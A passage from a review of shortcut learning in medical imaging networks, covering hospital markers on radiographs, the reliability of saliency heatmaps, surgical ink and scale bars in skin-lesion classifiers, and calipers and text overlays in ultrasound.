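A network can also score higher at a new hospital than at the one that supplied its training data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network on NIH radiographs and tested it in Vietnam, where its average AUC for ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. They attribute this to cleaner labels, since panels of five radiologists had labelled the Vietnamese images while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. At Stanford, the same network had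 an AUC above 0.82 for fluid in the lungs, but with the threshold chosen at the NIH, its sensitivity for that finding fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

### Reading heatmaps

A heatmap shows an estimate of how much each part of the image, such as the letter or the bone, influenced the score. The methods compute this estimate in different ways. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a coarser variant, does this for the regions of a late layer in the network. SHAP divides the image into patches, hides many combinations of them, and gives each patch a share of the resulting change in score.

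Yi's study shows why heatmaps need careful interpretation. For the original images, 89% of the heatmaps emphasised the labels. After the team covered the labels and retrained, 91% emphasised bones or other anatomy. Some shift towards anatomy was inevitable, because no letters were left to highlight. The 89% is more informative, but only if the heatmap method does not highlight letters that a network ignores.

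Researchers can check this by planting a tag in the training images, since they then know what the heatmap should show. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added a hospital tag to the lower left corner of CheXpert radiographs of patients with enlarged hearts. They varied the share of these patients who had the tag from 0% to 100% and added no tags to images without the condition. The test images had the same share of tags as the training images. The AUC rose with that share and was almost 1 when every positive image had a tag, so the worst network had the highest score.

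They then selected test images on which adding the tag changed the network's diagnosis, to be sure the network was using it. For each heatmap, they measured how much of the tag lay within the most influential 10% of pixels. SHAP scored extremely well on the tag but poorly on bright vertical lines, another planted artefact. Attri-Net, a network that bases its diagnosis directly on the maps it displays, gave the best results across all the artefacts.

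The gradient methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation, one of them, gave similar results whether or not the network had learned to use the artefact.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the tag "MGH" to hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. To test whether a network relied on the tag, they took images that it had placed in other age groups, added the tag, and counted how many moved into the pre-puberty group. They classed the network as reliant if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for this tag and two other planted artefacts.

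The team compared the heatmaps from both kinds of network with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. The scores below measure how visually similar they were. As a rule of thumb, the team considered 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high.

| Heatmap method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
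| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Every method scored higher when the network relied on the tag. But even for networks that ignored the tag, three of the four methods scored in the moderate range, and Integrated Gradients scored just below that range. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding a tag that the network used, but it was also the worst for false alarms. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, unless the same method doesn't highlight the tag for a network known to ignore it.

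Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that such similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy task with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 when compared with the ideal heatmap, barely below the perfect score of 1.000. The absolute scores in the table may therefore mean little, but the difference between its columns is still informative.

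As an alternative, they trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether a network relied on a planted artefact. They trained 100 networks that did and 100 that did not, and used 70 of each to train the classifier. When the artefact was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right for 80% of the heatmaps from the remaining networks. It was right for 84% when the image showed the shape they had paired with the square but not the square itself. The heatmaps contained evidence of the shortcut that a person would often miss. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly that fault, and a hospital usually has only one network and does not know what is wrong with it.

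People did less well in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which asked 200 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The models identified dog breeds, so the experiment tested general skill with explanations, not radiologists' judgement. For models that relied on a planted artefact, participants who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible artefacts.

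Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance. It can therefore test for a suspected shortcut, such as a hospital tag, but does not help with markings that nobody has thought to check.

A heatmap that stays on the anatomy also gives little reassurance. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of influence inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. An even spread gives 1. For their convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and false alarms. Adding this measure to the network's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC. It made detection worse in Vietnam, because alarms whose heatmaps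 concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Vietnam.

### OSCAR: comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset

Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations) to replace the inspection of single heatmaps with a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. Take the network under audit and train two more. One learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts it. The other learns to predict the shortcut itself, for example the patient's sex.
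2. Make a heatmap from each network for every test image, divide the heatmaps into regions, and rank the regions by their average influence.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how closely the audited network's ranking follows the shortcut network's, beyond what the balanced network's ranking would explain.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Call the audited network's ranking T, the shortcut network's S and the balanced network's B, and write r(T,S) for the ordinary correlation between T and S. Then

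partial correlation = [r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(S,B)²)].

If T and S correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with B at 0.5, the partial correlation between T and S, controlling for B, is (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.73. A high value means that the audited network uses the same image regions as the shortcut network, and that the diagnosis does not explain this overlap.

The team tested OSCAR on chest radiographs, brain scans and photographs of celebrities, with sex or gender as the shortcut each time. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 when the shortcut was strongly linked to the label in the training data. On the chest radiographs, they fell towards zero as the team added counterexamples to the training set, as a measure of reliance should.

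A common alternative, which tests whether a simple classifier can recover the shortcut from the network's internal values, did not behave this way. For one design of chest network, the classifier recovered the patient's sex almost as well from the balanced version (AUC 0.909) as from the heavily biased one (0.924). A network can therefore encode a feature without relying on it much. Likewise, the finding in the pneumonia study that a network could identify the hospital does not by itself show reliance on that information.

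OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. The team used these maps to give those regions less weight at test time, without retraining. In one network that classified hair colour in the celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. On the chest radiographs, it rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. The method may have helped less there because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the whole chest.

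The team did not test OSCAR on printed text, which might suit the method better because it is more compact. An auditor could train the shortcut network to recognise a hospital's marker instead of the patient's sex. OSCAR would still depend on the quality of the heatmaps, and the main experiments used Grad-CAM, one of the gradient methods that did poorly with Sun and colleagues' planted artefacts. OSCAR also assumes that a given region shows roughly the same thing in every image, but a technologist can place a lead marker in different parts of the image.

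## Ink, rulers and scale bars on skin images

A marking can also predict disease within a single clinic, because it roughly reflects the opinion of a clinician who has already examined the patient. A dermatologist who suspects that a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may outline it with a surgical pen before cutting it out, or lay a ruler beside it to record its size. A mole that looks harmless is less likely to get either.

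As with the word "PORTABLE" on a chest radiograph, an external test may miss a network's reliance on ink, and the network's output partly reflects what the clinician already thinks. The network may also score a harmless mole too high if someone marked it for another reason, and a melanoma too low if nobody has suspected it yet.

*Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) measured how often ink marking a biopsy site appears with each diagnosis in 12,563 ordinary close-up photographs of skin. A network trained to outline ink found it on 58% of melanomas and 48% of moles. By the earlier formula for a single marking, ink alone would separate melanomas from moles with an AUC of only 0.55. The gap may be wider in everyday practice, because laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis in this collection, which means that even the moles had concerned a clinician enough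 to take a sample.

Ink might also indicate how advanced a cancer is. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) describes a network for telling early melanomas from invasive ones, and mentions a theoretical risk that clinicians outline the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas.

### The same moles with and without ink

The best-known study of surgical ink is *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues. They tested a convolutional network approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (photographs taken through a lit magnifying lens).

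The team photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas without ink and again after marking the skin with gentian violet, a purple surgical dye. They then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | Share of flagged lesions that were melanoma | AUC |
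|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 56% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 28% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 88% | 0.993 |

The network raised 41 more false alarms with ink than without it, and detected one more melanoma. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart (76.0% to 89.8% without ink, 36.7% to 55.2% with it), but a difference of one melanoma in 23 could easily be due to chance.

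Melanomas made up 18% of the lesions in this test and would be much rarer in a screening clinic. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. At the rates measured on unmarked lesions, the network would flag about 19 melanomas and 156 moles, so 11% of the flagged lesions would be melanomas. If every lesion had ink around it, the network would flag all 20 melanomas and 531 moles, and fewer than 4% of the flagged lesions would be melanomas.

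The AUC fell much less than the specificity because it depends only on the order of the scores. If ink raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but many more moles would cross the threshold for an alarm. The measured change was close to such a uniform shift. The test set contains 2,461 pairs of one melanoma and one mole, and the network scored the mole higher in about 76 of them without ink and about 192 with it. The AUC of 0.922 was measured with ink on every lesion. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, the scores of inked moles would be compared with those of unmarked melanomas, which could lower the AUC further.

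### Why the paired photographs support a causal claim

The researchers photographed each lesion with and without ink, so the patient, the diagnosis and the mole's shape and colour were the same in both photographs. They inked every lesion, benign or malignant, whereas in a hospital archive the inked lesions probably looked worse to begin with. Any overall rise in the scores must therefore come from the ink or from some other difference between the two photographs.

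Two photographs of the same skin always differ slightly. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how such differences affect Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier from the German company FotoFinder. It is very likely a later version of the network in the ink study. They took 2,744 images of 385 lesions, repeating photographs and varying the zoom and rotation. The classifier's verdict changed between images of the same lesion 7.5% of the time.

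At that rate, about eight of the 107 moles would change category between two photographs, some in each direction. In the ink study, the number of flagged moles rose by 41. Chance differences between photographs cannot plausibly explain this increase, but a consistent difference in how the team took the marked photographs could have contributed.

The ink study's heatmaps highlighted the blue markings, but they were made with a gradient method, which can highlight a marking that a network ignores. The paired photographs are therefore much stronger evidence. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) adds purple dots to synthetic pictures of skin to run a similar test on a model that handles both images and text.

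The cropped images are less useful for measuring the effect of ink because cropping also removes surrounding skin, hair and shadows, and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. One of these changes probably helped the network, which flagged 3 moles in the cropped images and 17 in the unmarked photographs. If cropping had only removed the ink, the two results should have been about the same. The experiment did not include cropped versions of the unmarked photographs, which could have separated the effect of these other changes from that of the ink. The fall from 84.1% to 45.8% is therefore a fairer estimate of the damage from ink than the larger gap between 97.2% and 45.8%.

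### Six designs of scale bar

Many dermoscopic images include a scale bar, a printed or digital ruler that shows the size of the lesion. Melanomas are usually larger than benign moles, so a scale bar can provide legitimate diagnostic information as well as indicate that a clinician found the lesion suspicious.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, by then trained on more than 150,000 images, again on 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added a different manufacturer's scale bar to each of six copies of every lesion's image, which gave 910 images including the originals. This comparison is even better controlled than photographing a lesion twice, because everything outside the bar is identical.

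Without a scale bar, the network detected 20 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bar designs significantly reduced specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. The mildest of these four increased the number of false alarms from 13 to 60, and the worst led the network to flag all 107 moles. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7% (22 of 23) with any bar, so the network missed at least one melanoma even when it flagged every mole.

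Two of the designs also significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 means that the network ranked melanomas above moles little better than chance, although the lesions had not changed. A clinic could correct a general rise in scores by choosing a higher threshold, but that would not fix poor ranking. For the other harmful designs, a higher threshold might have recovered much of the lost specificity, but only if every image had the same bar.

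The two studies share a trial registration and have the same numbers of moles and melanomas, so they may have used the same patients and can't be treated as fully independent evidence. Each had only 23 melanomas, too few to detect a modest change in sensitivity.

There are several possible reasons why some designs do harm and others do not:

- **Training frequency:** Clinics buy equipment from different manufacturers. One design may have come mostly from a clinic that sees many melanomas, which would be the hospital shortcut again.
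- **Unfamiliarity:** A network may give unpredictable scores to a pattern that was absent from its training images. A bar could then raise the scores without ever having gone with melanoma.
- **Appearance:** A thick, dark or long bar changes more of the picture than a thin one, and its edges may activate the same pattern detectors as the edge of a melanoma.

Testing these explanations would require changing a bar's thickness, colour and position one at a time, because commercial designs can differ in all three at once. Counting how often each design appears in the training images for each diagnosis would provide the decisive evidence on training frequency.

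### How strong is the explanation from training data?

Winkler and colleagues say that ink markings may have been more common on the melanomas in the training set, and that the network may have learned the association. Outsiders cannot check this because the training images are proprietary.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) tested ways of removing such a bias, but first had to create one. The researchers removed benign lesions with surgical markings from a set of public ISIC archive images and added altered copies of the marked melanomas. They did the same with rulers. They adjusted the number of copies until their network was about as biased as the commercial one. This shows that an unequal share of markings in the training images can cause the bias, but not that it did so in the commercial network.

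Pfau and colleagues' results point to another possible contributor. Ink appeared in 66% of all their photographs but only 58% of those showing melanoma. It was more common in photographs of basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer (74%), and actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage (76%). If a network learned only from these frequencies, ink should not count as evidence for melanoma over those two conditions. Yet the heatmaps gave ink more influence in melanoma images than in most others. When ink had more influence, accuracy was higher for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, often dark growth) and lower for everything else. This pattern would be expected if ink pushed the network towards those two diagnoses.

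The team suggests that ink may do this because it looks like dark skin pigment, though they say the idea needs testing. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) list blue-white veil, a hazy area that dermatologists associate with melanoma, among the features that human annotators most often confuse with ink. A network that had correctly learned to look for blue-grey pigment might therefore respond to purple ink even if it had seen few inked melanomas.

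There is strong evidence that ink and some scale bars changed the commercial network's scores. A plausible but untested explanation is that the network learned to associate these markings with certain diagnoses because they were unevenly distributed in the training data. If so, balancing the markings across diagnoses should help, but it may not if the network instead mistakes ink for pigment.

### A small average effect can hide reliance on ink

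Pfau and colleagues also show how a standard comparison can miss the problem. Their network had an average AUC of 0.744 on photographs with ink and 0.773 on those without. A second network, trained on images where ink was equally common for every diagnosis, scored 0.746 with ink and 0.744 without. These figures could suggest that ink made little difference.

They then blanked out the lesion and everything else except the ink. The original network still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the photographs. The balanced network's prediction changed to "other", a category for less common diagnoses, for 79% of them. The team considered this the better response because it is close to giving no diagnosis. Some unchanged predictions may be coincidence, because a network must output one of seven categories even for a nearly blank image. Still, the difference between the networks suggests that balancing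 the ink changed how the network behaved, even though it barely changed the AUC.

The shape and colour of the ink did not seem to predict the diagnosis. A network trained on the ink alone classified 28% of images correctly, no better than always choosing the most common category. But every training image for that network contained ink, so the experiment could not test whether the presence of ink helps predict the diagnosis.

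### Rulers, ink and patches in the public ISIC images

The ISIC archive supplies most of the public images that researchers use to train skin cancer classifiers. For *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched the 25,331 images from the archive's 2019 competition and found ruler marks on 3,445 (13.6%) and ink on 621 (2.5%). Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled 19,000 images from the same competition, and 1,211 from two other collections, for rulers, ink, coloured patches and four other features. They counted a ruler as present even if only one tick was visible. A stricter or looser rule can change the totals considerably.

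Studies disagree about how strongly the markings correlate with the diagnosis. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between ruler marks or black frames and malignancy. But *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* found modest correlations, and the gap in Pewton and Yap's audit implies that the presence of a measuring device alone would predict the diagnosis with an AUC of just 0.52. The archive combines images from many clinics, so the correlation can vary with the selection of images.

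Networks can detect the markings easily even when the correlation is weak. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, networks trained to find each feature reached an AUC of 0.982 for rulers, 0.978 for ink and 0.982 for patches. With 90% of each image covered, the AUC was still 0.881 for rulers, 0.814 for ink and 0.979 for patches.

The researchers then built a "trap set" by selecting training images in which the markings and other artefacts strongly predicted the diagnosis, and test images in which the relationship was reversed. One network trained this way had an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test but 0.785 on ordinary images from a teaching atlas. Networks will therefore learn from these features when the link to the diagnosis is strong enough. In the unaltered archive, the link for any single marking may be too weak to do much harm to performance.

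Even so, something outside the lesion helps networks trained on ISIC images. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered each lesion with a black box that hid about 70% of the picture, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still reached an AUC of 0.711. When the later debiasing study also replaced the background with an average of the training images, the AUC fell to 0.598. With the lesion visible, the same replacement lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815.

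The background contains healthy skin, which may hold useful information, as well as rulers, ink and shadows. The debiasing study suggests that a network might combine many weak cues, but that the main cause is more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. If so, removing every ruler would leave much of the problem in place.

Heatmaps are a poor way to tell whether a network relies on rulers. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a bright ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images from HAM10000, one of the collections that make up the 2019 competition set. Its heatmap method, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlighted the ruler because the method responds strongly to sharp edges. The researchers set that corner of the heatmap to zero before using the heatmap to locate the lesion.

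Coloured patches are adhesive markers placed on the skin near the lesion. No images in the teaching atlas contain them, so a good result on the atlas cannot show whether a network trained on ISIC images relies on the patches. A later section covers attempts to penalise networks for attending to the patches during training.

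## Calipers and screen text in ultrasound

An overlay on an ultrasound image can reveal more than ink on the skin does, because it often names the structure in the picture and marks its edges. During a pregnancy scan, for example, a sonographer finds a good view of the baby's head, freezes the picture, types a label, places calipers on either side of the skull and saves the result. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues reproduce one fetal head image that includes abbreviations for the diameter of the head and the age of the pregnancy.

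A network trained on saved ultrasound images learns from structures that are already labeled and measured. But many of the intended uses, such as identifying the view or outlining an organ, come during the live scan, before anyone has typed or measured anything. A hospital's lead markers still appear on its X-rays when it uses a network trained on them, but calipers are missing from the live scan even on the machine that supplied the training images. Testing on saved images, even from another hospital, won't expose a network's reliance on text and calipers.

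Developers have known about this risk for a decade. *SonoNet* (2016) describes an early network for recognising fetal views in real time. Its developers erased the sonographers' annotations from the images so that the network would not learn from them.

### Recognising the view

Sonographers estimate a fetus's weight from three standard planes, which are prescribed cross-sections of the head, abdomen and femur (thigh bone). In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort third-trimester images into these planes and "other". All 2,830 training images had text and calipers on them, and the words and the arrangement of the calipers depend on the plane.

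Over ten training runs, the network was right on 97.0% of test images with overlays and 85.6% of those without. The unmarked images were also worse pictures, because sonographers annotate their best ones. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, head images averaged 3.76 with overlays and 2.92 without. Quality cannot explain most of the gap, though, since networks trained on cleaned images were right on up to 93.8% of the same unmarked images. (A later section compares ways of cleaning them.)

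### Outlining organs in fetal scans

In segmentation, a network outlines a structure by deciding whether each pixel belongs to it. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the doctor's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A network that marks 80 of an organ's 100 pixels, and no others, scores 160/180, or 89%. A network that marks none of them scores 0.

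A network trained for this task could use the overlay as evidence that the femur is present and then trace the bone's edge from the texture. Without the overlay, it might leave out a femur that is plainly visible. The task seemed safe from shortcuts because the word "femur" does not show where the bone ends, so a network that relied on the word should be unable to draw an outline. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, reply that this argument addresses only false positives, which are outlines drawn where there is no organ.

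The team used 3,775 third-trimester images of the mother's cervix and the fetal head, abdomen and femur. A doctor outlined 13 structures in them, and an experienced expert checked the outlines. The team trained a network on 80% of the images and tested it on a held-out 10%, with the overlays in place and again after inpainting them (replacing them with texture estimated from their surroundings).

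They also ran the network on 110 screen recordings from one hospital, 100 showing the head, abdomen and femur and 10 showing the cervix. In each recording, the sonographer froze the picture and then added text and calipers. The team compared the network's outlines from before and after the overlays appeared. The underlying ultrasound picture did not change, so a network that ignored overlays would score 100%.

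| Dice score (%) | Head | Abdomen | Femur | Cervix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the doctor, overlays present | 76.97 | 82.06 | 93.82 | 76.29 |
| Agreement with the doctor, overlays inpainted | 70.85 | 78.85 | 91.84 | 71.81 |
| Agreement before and after annotation, original network | 89.07 | 94.75 | 91.51 | 82.42 |
| Agreement before and after annotation, network trained on cleaned images | 98.39 | 98.53 | 95.38 | 97.00 |

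Inpainting the overlays lowered the network's agreement with the doctor by 2 to 6 points. Differences in picture quality between marked and unmarked scans cannot explain the drop, because the test compared two versions of the same images. The inpainted patches might explain it, since the network had never seen any in training. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because the outlines also shifted in the unaltered recordings as the sonographer added the overlays.

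Training on cleaned images made the outlines much more stable, especially for the cervix. The score measures only stability, so a network that drew the same wrong outline before and after annotation would still score 100%.

The failures were also uneven, which the averages don't show. For the femur, the original network's before-and-after scores averaged 91.51, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points. No score can exceed 100, so some recordings must have scored far below the average. If the network had lost the femur completely in 4 of the 100 recordings and scored about 95 in the rest, the average and standard deviation would be close to those reported. Other patterns could produce similar figures, but this one fits the prediction that the network would miss whole structures.

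In another experiment in the paper, a network missed regions even though the images had no overlay. Convolutional networks commonly add a border of zeros around an image so that they can process the pixels at its edge. In skin images from the ISIC archive, the lesion is usually near the centre, so pixels close to that border are almost always healthy skin. A network trained on these images tended to miss the parts of lesions near the edge, and training on randomly cropped images fixed this. For the fetal network, missing calipers may have had a similar effect to the zeros, signalling that there was nothing to outline.

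### Finding thyroid nodules

The damage was far greater when the task was to find thyroid nodules, which are growths in a gland in the neck. A detector has to draw a box around the nodule. Clinicians usually place two or four calipers where the nodule touches the sides of that box, so the marks nearly show where the box should go.

In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images* (2020), Yao, Yan and colleagues trained a detector on 1,791 marked images from a Chinese hospital. For testing, they collected 668 unmarked images and had clinicians add marks to copies, which allows a paired comparison like photographing a mole with and without ink.

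The main measure was average precision, which combines how many nodules a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct (100% is perfect). A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the total area the two covered. The team also trained detectors on altered versions of the same 1,791 images.

| Training images | Average precision, marked test images | Average precision, unmarked test images | Nodules found in unmarked images |
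|---|---|---|---|
| Original marks | 99.5% | 27.5% | 46.1% |
| Marks erased by hand in Photoshop | 73.8% | 83.4% | 68.9% |
| Marks inpainted by a network | 89.0% | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| Some real marks removed, false ones added | 98.6% | 76.2% | 68.3% |

The first detector looked nearly perfect on test images with marks, but on images without them it missed more than half of the nodules, and the paper's figures imply that only about 29% of the boxes it drew were correct. A detector of the same design did well on unmarked images after training on inpainted images, which shows that the nodules were visible enough to learn from.

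The team then trained a classifier to decide whether a small crop of an image contained a nodule. They added false marks to the training crops without nodules, so that every training crop had marks and their presence could not distinguish the two groups. The classifier was 98.4% accurate when all the test crops had marks too. Accuracy fell to 76.7% when the crops without nodules had no marks, and to 64.5% when none of the crops had marks.

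Removing the false marks from the 865 test crops without nodules added 383 errors, so the classifier must have reported nodules in at least 44% of those crops. Removing the real marks from the 896 test crops with nodules added 215 errors, so it must have missed at least 24% of the nodules. Giving every image a mark had not taught the classifier to ignore marks. It may have learned to judge the tissue by its position relative to them, and it had never seen a crop without any.

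A second version of the classifier was between 93.0% and 95.9% accurate on all three tests. Its training included a penalty, called a variational information bottleneck, that discourages a network from retaining image details that do not help predict the label.

At least two differences could explain why the thyroid detector lost so much more performance than the fetal network. A fetal organ has a fairly predictable shape and place in a standard plane, while a nodule can appear in many parts of the gland. Also, the fetal test used images with the calipers inpainted, which may leave faint traces, whereas the unmarked thyroid images had never had calipers.

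### Text and calipers in breast and ovarian images

Public datasets can understate how often text appears in routine scans. In *BUSClean*, Bunnell, Hung and colleagues (2024) found text on 17% of the images in the public dataset BUSI and calipers on 16%. Of 430 images from clinics in Hawaii, 398 (93%) had text and 89 (21%) had calipers. US guidelines call for much of this text, including which breast the image shows, the position of the probe and the distance from the nipple.

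On 31 of the Hawaiian images, the text revealed something clinicians already knew, such as a biopsy or other procedure, or a clip or marker left in the breast. The team could not identify these features from the file header alone. The sample contained only examinations with negative, benign or probably benign results, so it cannot show whether text is more common on images of cancer.

In BUSI, text is more common on benign images than on malignant ones, although Bunnell and colleagues suggest that sonographers may write more on images that look suspicious. Before removing duplicates, Pawłowska and colleagues counted text on 23% of the benign images, 10% of the malignant ones and 4% of the normal ones. Measurement marks were also more common on benign images (22%) than on malignant ones (15%), and no normal image had them.

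The formula for a single marking gives measurement marks alone an AUC of 0.60 for separating lumps from normal breasts, but only 0.54 for separating benign from malignant lumps. In the second comparison, a mark would count as evidence against cancer. A network that learned to associate marks with benign lumps could give a cancer too low a score in a clinic that measures every lump.

Calipers may matter more for outlining. Bunnell and colleagues argue that a network given calipers only has to fill in the boundary between them and may never learn to find the lesion. They cite four papers that used BUSI without mentioning any filtering of calipers. But about 80% of the lumps in BUSI have no measurement marks, so a network trained on the whole set can't rely on calipers alone. In the thyroid study, by contrast, every training image had marks.

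Calipers can be common in ultrasound images without affecting a model's diagnosis. In *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, a study of ovarian tumours, about 80% of both the benign and the malignant images had calipers, so their presence was almost useless for telling the two apart. The model had a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 79.1% on images with calipers, compared with 89.6% and 82.4% on images without them. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the model's outputs. They did not compare the same images with and without calipers, so the evidence is weaker, but the result is what one would expect when calipers are equally common in both classes. It does not show that calipers would be harmless if the task were to find the tumour.

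### Using calipers on purpose

Calipers can also save doctors work. *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Nodules in Thyroid Ultrasound* (2020) describes two ways of using them to train networks, with data from 1,278 nodules. The first trained a network on rough outlines generated from the calipers, so nobody had to draw any by hand. It reached a Dice score of 85.1%, compared with 90.4% for a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. The second combined hand-drawn outlines with automatic guidance from the calipers and reached 93.1%. With that guidance, fewer hand-drawn outlines were needed to match a network trained without it.

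A network can legitimately use calipers as a guide if they will be present when people use it and if its task is not to find the nodule. For example, a sonographer might measure a nodule, which marks its position, and then ask software to trace its full outline. The same network would be a poor choice for live scanning or for searching unmeasured images for missed nodules, and its 93.1% score would not predict its performance on those tasks. It would also be a poor check on the sonographer's measurement, because a misplaced caliper could shift the outline.

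The rough outlines are different because the calipers serve as training labels. In principle, developers could generate an outline from the calipers, erase them from the image and train on the result. The network would then have to find the edge from the tissue, and could later work on images without calipers.

Some newer models explicitly ask the user for the location. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) presents SonoBase, which outlines whatever is inside a box supplied by the user. Its average Dice score over 14 datasets was 89.6%, compared with 77.6% for MedSAM3, a medical model that received a text description as well as the box. A box provides much the same information as four calipers, but users know they have to supply it, so they are unlikely to mistake the score for a measure of how well the model locates structures.

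### Ultrasound foundation models in 2025 and 2026

SonoBase is a foundation model, a large model that is trained on a broad collection of images and that researchers can adapt to many tasks. If such a model learns to rely on overlays, every system built from it could rely on them too. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the source of the shortcut would be hard to trace, because the original training images may not be available and the shortcut could also come from the data used to adapt the model.

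*USF-MAE* (2025) describes a foundation model trained on about 370,000 ultrasound images from 46 public datasets. The model learns by reconstructing images with some squares hidden, and the loss is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. Failing to redraw a bright letter on dark tissue would add heavily to this loss, so training on unaltered images would reward learning the shapes of letters and calipers. The developers erased labels, arrows, lesion outlines and measurements before training.

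Researchers have continued this practice when adapting the model. *Deep Learning Analysis of Prenatal Ultrasound for Identification of Ventriculomegaly* (2025), a study of enlarged fluid spaces in the fetal brain, warns that text may bias what a model learns. The team removed calipers, arrows and labels before training. *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025) also shows text being removed from fetal kidney images.

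Overlays can bring back the hospital shortcut when researchers combine datasets. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) lists 527 in-house cases, 356 of them with heart disease, and 280 cases from a public collection, all healthy. If the two groups were pooled, a marking found on every in-house case and no public one would by itself predict heart disease with an AUC of 0.81. The team removed text, measurements and annotations from all its cohorts in the same way. On the cleaned images, the foundation model FetalCLIP had an AUC of 0.867. If the removal was complete, overlays cannot have contributed to that figure, though other differences between the sources might have.

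Researchers can also leave out heavily marked images. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared ultrasound foundation models on 21 tasks from 12 datasets. It excluded BUSI because of concerns about its quality, and LEPset because its images were heavily annotated. The best model's average Dice score for tumours and other abnormalities (79.4%) was lower than the worst model's for normal anatomy (80.1%). The benchmark does not erase overlays from the datasets it kept, so any that remain could still affect the results.

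In *Significant reduction in manual annotation costs in ultrasound medical image database construction*, a hospital team similarly selected 8,500 thyroid images without arrows or measurement marks. This avoids the artefacts of erasing marks, but unmarked images can differ in other ways, as the lower quality scores of the unmarked fetal images show. Mikolaj and colleagues also point out that researchers can link national screening archives to records of what later happened to the patients. Training a network to recognise rare diseases may depend on those archives, but many of their images contain calipers. Developers need a way to erase the marks before using these images, and tools such as *Echo-DM* (2026) attempt this.

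## Where in the network text is detected

Besides erasing markings from images, researchers can search a trained network for the parts that respond to text. If they find any, they may be able to switch them off, or at least warn hospitals about them.
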